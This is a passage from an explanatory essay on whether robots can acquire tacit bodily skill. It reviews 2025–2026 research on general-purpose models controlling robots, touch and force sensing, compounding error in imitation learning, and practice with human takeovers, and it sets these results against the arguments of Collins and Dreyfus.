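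One would hope to see behaviour like this from somatic skill, but Generalist gives no figures for how often it works. The definition of mastery also leaves out how hard the task is. A new employee could meet this standard for box folding in a morning, but people don't usually call a joiner a master for hanging the same door quickly 200 times. Generalist does describe its tasks as simple and says some others it tried have not reached 99 per cent.

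### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

All of these policies learned from recordings of movement. Researchers have recently tried letting general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, control a robot directly, without training them on demonstrations of the task. The model uses camera images to work out where the gripper should go, sends a command, and repeats the process with new images.

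This works surprisingly well for some tasks. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME, a benchmark in which the robot has to remember, for example, how many times it has done something or where an object went. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1 per cent). The best policy on the public leaderboard, which had learned from demonstrations of these tasks, scored 60.8 per cent, though its developers report 75.5 per cent with nine times as much training data. A third system, which used GPT-6 Astra only as a planner, scored 79.1 per cent.

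Other results depend heavily on the tasks. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 per cent on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, ahead of several specialised robot policies. On RoboDojo, a simulated set of 42 tasks for two-armed robots, it scored only 29.8 per cent. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous version. Anthropic has also shown Fable 5.2 handling a Rubik's cube and unscrewing a bottle cap with a real robot, but gave no success rates.

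These results refute the view that a robot can do manual tasks only if someone demonstrates them, but they provide less evidence about bodily skill. In the RoboMME tests, GPT-6 Astra chose where the gripper should go, and other software turned each choice into joint movements. That software supplied most of the coordination that Polanyi's learner struggles to find, using equations that engineers had written down. This is apparently enough for moving objects around a table. RoboMME also tests memory more than dexterity.

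GPT-6 Astra did badly when it had to work out for itself how to grasp an object. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which the model wrote code for a real robot hand to pick up a toy. The hand never lifted the toy on the first attempt, and later code also failed, even after the model had summarised its mistakes and a person had given it a hint. When the model followed grasping scripts that people had written, the robot picked up the toy in every trial, although small disturbances and changes in an object's shape still affected its grip.

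Both outcomes bear on Collins's claim. People had written down how to grasp a toy with that hand in a form a machine could use, so this small piece of bodily skill was explicable in the ordinary sense. But a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing could not work it out. The toy was stationary, so the difficulty, as with Cook Ding's ox, was not a lack of time.

For other jobs, time is the main problem. According to 易, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision on RoboLab-120. A lightweight version of GR00T 2 predicts its next movements in about 0.124 seconds, about 1/150 of that time. Such comparisons depend on what researchers count as a decision. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures from the end of the last request for an observation to the start of the next movement, which includes any time the model spends calling other tools.

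The delays add up over a task. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.82 minutes per attempt on one simulated benchmark and 28.43 minutes on RoboDojo. That was roughly nine or ten times as long as specialised policies took, although the conditions were not identical. Some tasks with real robots took about 20 minutes because the model repeatedly retried and corrected itself.

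Collins argues that a cyclist on the Moon would have time to balance by following rules, which helps to explain why a controller as slow as GPT-6 Astra can succeed. A rider who needed 18.56 seconds for each decision would need gravity more than 3,000 times weaker than the Earth's. A block on a table also allows time for slow decisions, because it stays where it is while the model computes its next move. GPT-6 Astra can therefore replace some bodily skill with deliberation, as Collins's argument predicts, but only in jobs where nothing slips, tips or sets during that time.

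Trying again does not always help. *AgentRoboCritic* describes a test in which an agent had to water a plant with a simulated robot hand. The agent ran out of time on the first attempt, and on another it pulled the trigger while pointing away from the plant. It succeeded on an attempt with feedback, after 12,536 control steps.

It is more practical for the fast policy to make the movements while the slow model supervises. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested a hybrid system in which π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 steps, and GPT-6 Astra either lets the robot carry out up to 15 of them or replaces them with a short correction. The robot followed π0.5's proposals in 85.6 per cent of its steps, so most of the movement still came from a policy that had learned it from recordings, even with a much more capable model supervising.

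### Comparing robots with experienced workers

It is hard to tell from these results how robots compare with people skilled at the same jobs. The operators who matched π0.7 were using an unfamiliar machine. GPT-6 Astra equalled or beat the human score on 13 of the 16 RoboMME tasks, but the people tested chose from a set of ready-made robot skills instead of using their own hands. GEN-1 worked faster than its demonstrators, but nobody timed it against an experienced packer. BMW presumably employs people who clip cables to door panels all day, but Chisari and colleagues do not say how fast those people work or how often they make mistakes.

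A useful comparison would give the robot and the workers the same parts for a full shift and count the time spent clearing up after failures. Inspectors would judge the quality of the results without knowing who had made them. Quality matters because a barely acceptable fold and an excellent one count equally towards a success rate.

On the tasks its developers chose, GEN-1 passes the easiest of the four tests of capture, which is making the same product under fixed conditions. FLUX-mimic passes this test for foam parts but not reliably for cables.

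The evidence on varied materials is thinner. Chisari and colleagues placed the parts in five or six different arrangements for each task, but the parts did not vary much. They also worked in a dedicated cell with even lighting and a plain background. Foam changes shape when touched, so handling it required some adjustment, and π0.7's mixed laundry is a better test still. None of these tasks resembles working a board with awkward grain, where the worker has to change technique partway through.

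GR00T 2 has the clearest numbers on recovery from mishaps. 易 reports that NVIDIA had it assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. On its own it succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. When a reasoning model checked its progress and dealt with dropped parts, it succeeded 97 or 98 times. The reasoning model therefore prevented at least four-fifths of the failures without human help. This suggests that GR00T 2 could already make most of the necessary movements and often failed because it did not detect that something had gone wrong.

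None of the robots faced the strictest test, which is to judge whether the work is acceptable without being given a standard. In each case the researchers decided beforehand what counted as success.

Collins's prediction about somatic knowledge has held up so far. Robots have acquired coordination that nobody put into words, transferred it to different bodies and learned part of it by watching people. If there were a barrier in principle, one would expect progress to stall at a low level regardless of the data, but it has not stalled on the simplest tasks. Most people could learn these tasks within a few days, however, so the results do not show whether the same methods would work for planing, plastering or tailoring, which take years to learn.

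The robots with dexterous hands may have had their weakest results simply because they had to judge mainly from pictures whether a part was in place. FLUX-mimic was worst at clipping in a cable, and π0.5 failed every time at fitting a control unit to a bracket. A person doing either job can usually feel the part click into place under their thumb.

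## Touch, force and other signals the recording misses

Workers act on many signals that ordinary recordings leave out, such as the click of a part going into place. People also do badly without them. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* that someone with numb fingertips struggles to strike a match or button a shirt even when they can see what they are doing.

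A robot may fail at a job like this because its network cannot represent the skill, in which case a better network might succeed. It may also fail because the recordings lack the signal that the worker was responding to. Collins's scheme predicts success at bodily skills only for robots with suitable senses, so the failure of a robot that cannot feel a plug meeting its socket is not evidence against the scheme.

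### Two pieces of dough

A baker flattens two pieces of dough that look the same but differ in stiffness. She presses the soft one with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, and the stiff one with 15. The camera's images of the dough before she presses it are identical, even though the actions that follow are different.

Suppose engineers train a policy to minimise the squared difference between its force and hers. If it presses with force $a$, its average error is

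$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-15)^2$$

which is smallest when $a$ is 10. The policy therefore presses both pieces with 10 newtons, which is wrong for each of them and which the baker never did.

A policy that samples from the demonstrated actions, as flow matching allows, avoids the average but still cannot tell the pieces apart. If it presses with 5 newtons with probability $p$ and with 15 otherwise, its chance of being right is

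$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

It is right half the time whatever the value of $p$. A larger or otherwise better model would not help by itself, because it would receive the same image for both pieces and have to respond to both in the same way. More recordings would only add more pairs of identical images, which lack the information needed to tell the pieces apart.

A force sensor would distinguish stiff dough from soft, since stiff dough resists more as the finger starts to sink in. A camera might also do so by showing how the dough gives way, if the policy could adjust partway through the press. Or perhaps the soft piece was already slightly shinier, and a better model could use that difference. Showing the images to another baker is one way to check whether they contain enough information. If she can say how hard to press, the policy is failing to use information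 it has, but if she asks to touch the dough, the images lack something she needs.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to See and When to Feel*, ran a real experiment much like this one. A robot had to put a water bottle on one of two plates, depending on whether it was full or empty, but full and empty bottles looked identical. With cameras alone, the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, about as often as guessing would. The best policy that also used the turning forces at the arm's joints succeeded in 16 of 20.

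The robot needed the force signal, but a policy that simply combined joint forces with image features succeeded only three times. (Collisions and running out of time also counted as failures, so a policy could do worse than chance.) Policies trained this way tend to rely on the detailed images and neglect the force readings, which are noisy while the arm is moving freely. Lei and colleagues' method ignores the forces until the robot touches something.

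### Recording force and touch

A hand pressing on a hard surface stays in the same place whether it presses with 5 newtons or 15, so recording its position does not capture the difference. Engineers can add a sensor between the robot's wrist and its tool to measure the forces transmitted through the tool. Many robots can also estimate contact forces from the torques or electric currents in their joints.

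Other sensors go on the fingertips. Some are grids whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, some detect the movement of magnetic material, and some use a tiny camera to film a soft gel as it deforms. According to the workshop *Tactile Sensing for Robotic Foundation Models*, the usefulness of touch is now settled, and the main hardware question is which sensors could realistically equip large numbers of robots and people. Sensors that capture detailed data are often hard to deploy widely. Gloves are a practical compromise because people can wear them for hours.

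Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *RUMI*, built a hand-held gripper that matches a common industrial one and takes different fingertip sensors. They used it to teach a robot to fit a gear onto a pin so that its teeth meshed with the gears on either side. To include the demonstrator's force in the recording, they shifted each recorded position $z$ in proportion to the measured force $F$:

$$z' = z + \frac{F}{K}$$

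With $K$ set to 1,000 newtons per metre, a push of 10 newtons moves the target one centimetre beyond the surface. The robot cannot reach the target, so it keeps pushing against the surface. It fitted the gear in all 20 attempts after learning from the shifted positions, but in only 7 after learning from the original ones. When it failed, it often got the gear onto the pin but let go before pushing it all the way on. The same method raised its success at wiping a whiteboard from 7 to 16 out of 20.

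When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, the recording misses changes in the arm's stiffness as well as the force applied. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that people guiding the arm peeled a cucumber well in all ten attempts, taking about 14 seconds each, but the robot failed every time it replayed the movements. The person's muscles had made the arm stiffer or more yielding as they worked, and the researchers could not recover these changes from the recording, even with extensive tuning.

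### Demonstrating without feeling

When someone operates a robot remotely without force feedback, a sensor on the robot accurately records the forces used, but the person chooses them by eye.

Avdiu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation by having operators pack a fragile light bulb and a heavy transformer block. In one condition, the hand-held device locked when the virtual gripper touched the object, and how hard the operators squeezed after that set the grip force. They gripped the bulb with 5.7 newtons on average and the block with 22.8. In the other condition, they controlled only the gripper's width and had to judge the grip from the picture. They averaged 18.5 newtons on the bulb and 15.8 on the block. The operators in this condition failed to match their force to the object, like the policy that could not tell the pieces of dough apart.

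Policies trained on these demonstrations learned the same habits. The policy trained with feedback succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts with the bulb. The policy trained without it never succeeded, because its grip always exceeded the 10 newtons at which the simulated bulb broke. The block was less demanding, and the policy trained without feedback succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent for the policy trained with it. The gripper was also controlled differently in the two conditions, so the lack of feedback may not explain the whole difference.

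*PACE* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by keeping the operator, device and task the same and switching only the force feedback on or off. Demonstrations with feedback were more consistent and included more natural reactions to contact, such as backing away after a collision. In one simulated task in *ACE-F* (2025), lifting an object, people performed about equally well with and without feedback, but the policy trained on demonstrations with feedback did significantly better. Checking only whether each demonstration worked would have missed the benefit, as it did when Sun and colleagues varied the path and timing. Generalist gives the lack of force feedback as one reason teleoperation produces slower, less fluid movements than wearable devices.

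Operators do not always need force feedback, however. Lin and colleagues' best peeling demonstrations came from a desktop controller without it, which produced ten good peels out of ten. The robot's control system let the knife yield when it met resistance, correcting 500 times a second. Virtual-reality controllers produced only two good peels out of ten, mainly because the hand movements and tracking were too unsteady.

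### The same policy with and without touch

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a stronger model cannot replace a missing signal. They had a robot insert a key, two kinds of electrical plug, a USB connector and an Ethernet connector. In these tasks, the gripper often hides the point of contact once the parts meet. Each policy learned from the same demonstrations and then attempted each task 30 times.

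A small policy using only cameras succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. π0, a much larger model from Physical Intelligence, reached 19 per cent. Adding touch readings from the fingertips to the small policy raised its success rate to 46 per cent, so touch helped far more than using the larger model.

The full method reached a 91 per cent success rate by using the same readings in three ways. The policy uses a smoothed reading to decide whether to probe or push steadily. When the readings change suddenly, it corrects the first quarter of a second of its planned movements. During training, it also learns to predict how contact will change. Without the quick correction, the success rate fell to 67 per cent. A robot that carries out a planned chunk of movements without adjusting it can detect a collision but still not react in time.

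LingBot-Touch, which Han and colleagues at the company Robbyant released in November 2026, is a network that converts readings from different touch sensors into a common form. They trained it on almost 5,000 hours of touch recordings, two thirds from people wearing gloves and the rest from remotely operated robot hands. To avoid needing force labels, they placed each sensor's measuring points on a standard fingertip, hid 80 per cent of them, and trained the network to predict a compressed description of the hidden readings from the others.

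Han and colleagues added the trained network to four robot policies and tested them on 26 real tasks, with 20 attempts at each. They compared these policies with versions that received either no touch data or the raw sensor readings.

| Policy | No touch | Raw touch | LingBot-Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 21.6% | 28.7% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 48.1% | 54.7% | 69.9% |
| LingBot-VLA | 48.3% | 56.5% | 73.1% |
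| T-Rex | 45.4% | 56.6% | 68.6% |

The last two columns come from the same sensors, so the difference between them reflects how well the policy could use the signal. With only 200 demonstrations of most tasks, a policy has little chance to learn what raw touch readings mean. Raw readings sometimes lowered the score. LingBot-VLA's score for moving an egg fell from 65 to 29 per cent with them, and LingBot-Touch brought it back only to 66. When closing a zip, the same policy scored 11 per cent with no touch, 16 per cent with raw readings and 55 per cent with LingBot-Touch. Scores from 20 all-or-nothing attempts would be multiples of 5 per cent. Many of these are not, so they seem to include partial credit.

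LingBot-Touch also raised scores by 14 to 25 percentage points on a hand whose particular magnetic sensor was absent from its training data, though the data included other magnetic sensors. Touch recordings from one body can therefore help another, as video of people's hands can. But even with touch, the best policy averaged only 73 per cent.

In some tasks, force readings matter less than other design choices. Lin and colleagues' peeling policy succeeded with four potatoes out of five when it had force readings and three out of five when it didn't, a difference that could easily be luck. Switching from greyscale to colour images made it fail all five times, even with force readings. They think greyscale made the policy rely on the potato's shape instead of its texture. In *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025), force readings helped with three of four tasks, partly because a robot that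 missed a drawer handle detected no resistance when it pulled, and tried again. On the fourth task, fitting a nut, the policy did better without them.

Success rates can also hide the effect of leaving out force data. *GIFT* (2026) trained two policies for a robot hand on demonstrations from a sensing glove, one with the fingertip forces and one without. Both succeeded in all 25 attempts, but the one with force data typically gripped with 1.2 newtons and the other with 2.6. Either grip is safe for a sturdy cup, but the harder one might damage a ripe tomato.

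### Judging by feel, sound and smell

Workers also use their senses to judge the state of a material before deciding what to do. A plasterer presses a wall to check whether it is firm enough for the next pass, and a baker may smell that a crust is starting to burn. A recording that contains only the decision leaves out what the worker felt or smelled that led to it.

Robots have learned simple judgements by feel. With LingBot-Touch, π0.5's score for sorting objects by stiffness rose from 41 to 81 per cent on one hand and from 33 to 83 per cent on another. Its score for sorting mahjong tiles rose from 35 to 70 per cent. Avdiu and colleagues' robot sorted boxes by surface texture. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with touch and 9 of 20 without, when it made the same movement regardless of the box.

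These robots sort things into categories that the researchers chose in advance. A plasterer has to judge a gradual change, and the right moment to trowel depends on the wall, the weather and how much is left to do. None of these studies compared a robot with a tradesperson on this kind of judgement. In a fair test, both would examine the same patches of plaster, predict which were ready, and then trowel them to see who was right.

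The evidence on sound is harder to interpret. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that a model combining images from inside a fingertip with sound, motion and pressure raised policies' success by 63 per cent, but this figure does not show how much the sound contributed. *Robust Monitoring of Arc Welding Processes* (2026) describes how engineers already use sound, infrared radiation and vibrations of the molten pool to estimate how deeply a weld has penetrated the metal. This shows that the sound carries useful information, but it does not show that a machine has learned what an experienced welder listens for.

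None of these robots records smell. They may not always need to, because a camera or thermometer could also show that a crust is about to burn. But if the smell comes first, a robot trained on video will learn to open the oven later than the baker would, or at seemingly random times.

### When cameras and memory are enough

One reply is that much of what a hand feels also has visible effects, and a policy with a memory of recent images can infer it from them. *VISTA* (2026) argues that the limitation lies in what robots' cameras usually observe, not in vision itself. When a soft gripper is in view, its bending shows how hard it is pressing, much as the stretch of a spring balance shows a weight.

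*Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) used such a gripper to pick berries, grasp empty cans, turn objects in the hand and insert a plug. The researchers used measured forces to train a network to estimate force from images, and the robot then worked without a force sensor. The plug is particularly interesting because vision alone did badly in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A camera can evidently help even when the contact is hidden, if something that bends in response remains visible.

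*Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) generates imagined touch readings from images and the positions of the robot's joints. This may help a policy use information it already has, but it cannot help the policy tell apart two pieces of dough that produce the same images and joint positions, because the imagined touch would be the same too.

Vision is also enough for some trade work. *Human Predictive Control of Welding Robot through Generative AI Enhanced Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) cites models that learned from welders' demonstrations to adjust welding speed from images of the molten pool. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained to assemble valves used images, instructions and joint positions but no force readings, and succeeded in 91.8 per cent of 512 simulated tests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that simulators model contact forces poorly, so it is less clear how far this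 result applies to tight fits in real metal.

Vision helps least when nothing visible changes, as with the full and empty bottles, or when the visible change comes too late, as with a light bulb that cracks before it bends. In polishing, vision provides some of the information needed, but not all of it. In *Stage-Aware and Roughness-Constrained Diffusion Policy for Multi-Stage Robotic Polishing*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to polish spacecraft cabins, where patches that look alike may be at different stages of the work. Memory can help identify a patch's stage, but the roughness of the finish also depends on how hard the tool presses, so their policy uses a history of both images and contact forces.

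Most of the camera-only policies in these comparisons act on the current images or a very short history, so a longer memory might improve their results. But it is hard to learn how to use memory from recordings alone. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy and Choudhury (2022) studied learners that start without some information the expert has but can infer it from what has happened so far. On several control tasks, learners trained only on recordings did worse with access to this history than without it. Those with access tended to get stuck repeating their previous actions.

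The baker's dough suggests why. In her recordings, a press of 15 newtons usually follows one of 14, because she has already felt that the dough is stiff. A policy can therefore predict her next press very well by continuing from the previous one. But when the robot takes over, the previous press came from the policy's own prediction, and continuing from it repeats any mistake. Swamy and Choudhury found that policies could use the history properly if they also acted during training, because the training then included the results of their own actions.

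## Whether copying is enough or practice is needed

Swamy and Choudhury's policies improved once they acted during training, and apprentices also improve once they start doing the work. Someone learning to plaster may watch for weeks, but nobody expects her to produce a flat wall until she has tried and failed on a few. If skill comes only from doing, a robot could study a perfect recording of an expert, including every force and sound, and still lack the skill.

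### Dreyfus on how people become skilled

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who doubted that computers could drive, gave a detailed account of why practice matters. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, divides learning into five stages. A novice driver follows rules that anyone could apply, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which is harder to put into a rule. A competent driver knows more rules and cues than she can attend to, so she picks a goal, such as getting home quickly, and concentrates on what matters for it. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

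Dreyfus thought the crucial change came after competence. Because a competent driver chose her plan, she feels responsible for the result, and is pleased when it works and upset when it fails. These experiences strengthen the responses that worked and weaken the others, until she no longer needs the rules. He thought a learner who stays detached and just looks for better rules will not get past competence. But in his 2001 book *On the Internet*, he accepted that imitating a master saves an apprentice from searching at random for better methods.

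Dreyfus argues that learners need to experience the results of their own actions and to care about those results. On this account, recordings of finished work should not be enough, because they show somebody else's successes and very few failures, and the learner has nothing at stake. A robot can experience the results of its own actions but, as far as anyone can tell, does not care about them.

### How small mistakes compound

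Engineers have their own reason to doubt that copying is enough. One small mistake leads to others, a problem called compounding error. According to Physical Intelligence's web article *π∗0.6* (2025), getting a robot to succeed half the time using demonstrations alone is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in their 2010 paper *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They proved that

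$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon\, T^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the task, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's expected total cost, and $J(\hat{\pi})$ is that of the policy that copies them. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the policy's action would differ from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. The extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length, because a longer task has more steps where the policy can make a mistake and more steps afterwards where that mistake can add to the cost.

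Suppose a robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of a slip at each of 200 steps. If it never recovers from a slip, it will spend about 19 steps off course on average, below the bound of 40. If it recovers at once, so that each slip puts it off course for only one step, the average is 0.2. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the average to about 70 without recovery, but only to 0.4 with it.

In the 200-step task, a robot that takes ten steps to recover from a slip would spend about two steps off course. A robot that never recovers would have to slip a tenth as often to match that. Learning to recover can therefore be worth as much as a tenfold reduction in slips, but recordings of skilled people contain few recoveries to learn from.

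Later work improved the outlook for copying in some cases and worsened it in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra studied behaviour cloning with the usual log-probability objective. They showed that if one policy can learn from all the examples in a recording, the gap between its performance and the expert's need not grow faster than the length of the task, $T$, and in some settings need not grow at all. A recording of a longer task contains more examples, so the policy's error rate per step falls as the task gets longer, which cancels one of the two factors of $T$.

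This favourable result suits tasks where an action either matches the demonstrator's or doesn't. A robot arm never matches a person's movement exactly, so its accuracy depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink. If a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre grows by 5 per cent at each step, it will exceed 1.7 metres after 200 steps. If deviations instead shrink by 5 per cent at each step, the arm can add a new deviation of a tenth of a millimetre every time and never be more than about two millimetres out.

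In 2025, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that copying can fail even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. In such a system, the error of a simple copying policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth and consistent. A policy is simple in this sense if it responds smoothly to the current situation and always responds to the same situation in the same way. Using a more complicated policy can avoid the problem, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

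Zhang and colleagues proved that action chunks can keep a policy stable, which is one example of the first way to avoid these worst cases. They also analysed the second, in which engineers disturb the demonstrator's movements so that the recordings include corrections. It is less clear how much the worst cases matter for ordinary robots, since Lazzati and colleagues found no sign on their main benchmark that chunking helped by limiting the build-up of errors.

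### Recording mistakes on purpose

The simplest remedy is to ask demonstrators to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *SRT-H* to teach a surgical robot part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on each of two tubes, and cut each tube between the clips. Counting the movements back to the starting position, the task has 17 steps.

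*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes about 20 hours of recordings, with more than 18,000 demonstrations on organs from 34 pigs. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator started with an instrument in the wrong place, as if after a mistake, and then corrected it. To get many recordings from each organ, the demonstrators used clips that did not lock and closed the scissors fully only on the last repetition.

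The robot uses two policies. One takes recent camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next step of the operation or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns the instruction into movements. During training, a label distinguished ordinary recordings from recoveries, so the robot could learn when each behaviour was appropriate.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not seen before without anyone correcting it, though people still loaded the clips and changed the tools. The Wilson interval for eight successes out of eight is about 68 to 100 per cent, so the result shows that the robot could recover from errors but not that it is reliable enough for surgery. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the first policy chose the right next step 97 per cent of the time and made a new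 choice every three seconds, which works out to a wrong choice about once every 100 seconds. Some of these errors may only have been switching steps a moment too early or late, but the robot also missed grasps and overshot with the clip applier, and then corrected itself.

According to the same article, SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, although its movements were shorter and smoother. The test was also easier than an operation on a patient. The organs were outside the body, so there was no breathing or real bleeding, and Hansen and colleagues had excluded about 10 per cent of organs from the recordings because their anatomy was unusual. *SutureBot* (2025), a paper on robotic stitching, describes SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing.

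SRT-H learned nearly all of this by copying, not by trial and error, though according to the *SRT-H* project page its training included some fine-tuning of the instructions while the robot was in use. This is a problem for Dreyfus's claim that learners need their own successes and failures. But the recordings included deliberately missed grasps, which a good surgeon would never make in a finished performance.

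The demonstrators were two research assistants without clinical training, whom an experienced surgical resident had taught to do these steps. A person had to practise before the robot had anything to copy, but the robot did not need to practise itself.

### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

Demonstrators can stage only the mistakes they think of, and a robot may make others. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a method that collects examples from the robot's own mistakes. The current policy controls the robot, and an expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy, and repeat. If an expert could recover from any single mistake with only a limited loss in performance, the resulting policy's total loss relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the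 length of the task.

Labelling actions without carrying them out is difficult for physical work. Few joiners could watch a robot plane a door and state the correct wrist angle ten times a second. In a later version of the method, the person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail, and the policy learns from what they do next. This also records when a skilled person decides that a job is going wrong, which ordinary demonstrations leave out.

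Takeovers also have limits. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Physical Intelligence's article, points out that taking control partway through a movement is disruptive, and that even experts do not do it equally well every time. A takeover can fix a dropped cup but does little for qualities such as overall speed. When the robot in the study was folding T-shirts almost as fast as the person who had taught it, that person found it hard to give useful corrections.

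### Practising for a score

Reinforcement learning can improve a robot's movements using only a score, without anyone demonstrating better ones. The difficulty is working out which movements led to the score. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that cannot fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine. The failure happens during insertion, but the mistake may have been picking up the holder at the wrong angle.

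Amin and colleagues' method, Recap, handles this with a second network that looks at the scene and predicts how many more steps the robot needs to finish. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the network learns from these labels and the time each attempt took. Ignoring some rescaling, the score for a movement at time $t$ is

$$A_t = \left(n_t - n_{t+50}\right) - 50$$

where $n_t$ is the predicted number of steps remaining. Fifty steps take one second. If the prediction falls from 400 to 330 in that second, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the score is +20. If it falls only to 380, the score is −30. A bad grip on the coffee holder should therefore get a low score straight away, because the network has learned that such grips lead to long delays or failure.

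The policy then trains on all the recordings, with each movement labeled good or bad depending on whether its score was above a threshold. Movements from human takeovers always count as good. When the robot is working, the system gives the policy the "good" label so that it produces good movements. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them.

Amin and colleagues first trained π∗0.6 on demonstrations of each task and then let it practise. The table shows how much it practised and what that added.

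| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with takeovers | Improvement over demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Successes per hour up by 50% |
| Folding mixed laundry | 450 | 287 | Successes per hour more than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Successes per hour more than doubled |
| Building boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Successes per hour doubled |

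For T-shirts and shorts, copying alone brought the success rate close to its maximum, and practice mainly made the robot faster. For mixed laundry and espresso, practice also roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90 per cent for every task except mixed laundry, which Amin and colleagues measured on button-up shirts because these shirts were among the hardest items. In box building, the robot built fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice than before it, and improved only after the second.

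These comparisons probably understate the gap between plain copying and practice, because the model started with more than behaviour cloning. During its general training, it had already learned to distinguish better from worse movements in other people's demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove one fault. They laid a T-shirt out in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text, this was due to reinforcement learning alone, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with human corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot found the solution by itself.

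### Fitting a window

Three of the four tasks in the table mix practice with takeovers, so we cannot tell from them which was responsible. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*. Their simulated robot arm picks up a window half a metre square with a suction gripper and fits it into an opening with two millimetres to spare on each side. Windows jam easily in such a small gap, and an experienced installer frees one by pulling it back a little, turning it slightly and trying again. Jin and colleagues regard knowing when to pull back and how far to turn as tacit knowledge.

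One skilled operator recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control. Different versions of the system then practised for three hours, with a reward of 1 for fitting the window and 0 otherwise. In some versions, the same operator could take over when the window was about to jam. Jin and colleagues tested each version 100 times without help. In one set of tests the window started on a rack, and in the other it lay on the ground in varying positions.

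| Training | From a rack | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 78% | 75% |
| Also learning from them which actions lead to success | 85% | 87% |
| Practice without takeovers | 87% | 76% |
| Practice with takeovers | 100% | 100% |

Copying alone achieved most of the final success rate. Practice without takeovers improved little on the better of the two policies that had not practised, and did worse when the window started on the ground. Practice seems to have improved the easier part of the job, picking up the window. The robot did this in 94 per cent of attempts, compared with 84 per cent after plain copying. But once the window was in the opening, the robot finished the job 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent after plain copying.

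With takeovers, the robot fitted every window. The operator was in control for 12 minutes of the three hours in the first setting and 15 in the second. The operator took over when the window was starting to jam, a problem the robot would seldom have solved by chance. The robot also fitted windows of three sizes it had never practised with in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts, so it had not just memorised one set of movements.

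More correction from the operator did not always make the robot better. The system normally spent a short period only collecting attempts before it began learning from its practice, so that its estimates of success would reflect its own behaviour. When Jin and colleagues skipped this period, the operator had to take over for 40 minutes in the rack setting, yet the robot succeeded only 90 per cent of the time.

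Each figure comes from one training run with one operator, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The simulation also does not model how wood crushes under pressure or how sealant deforms. Still, the results suggest that "copying or practice" is too simple a choice, because the robot learned most from practice when a skilled person was there to show it what to do next.

Practice also needed a good starting point. A standard reinforcement learning method that had access to the demonstrations, but had not first learned to copy them, never fitted a window. But a version of Jin and colleagues' system that had learned from the demonstrations, and that chose one action at a time and practised without takeovers, never fitted one either. With a reward only at the end, it apparently could not find the whole sequence of pulling back, turning and trying again.

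### Beyond the teacher

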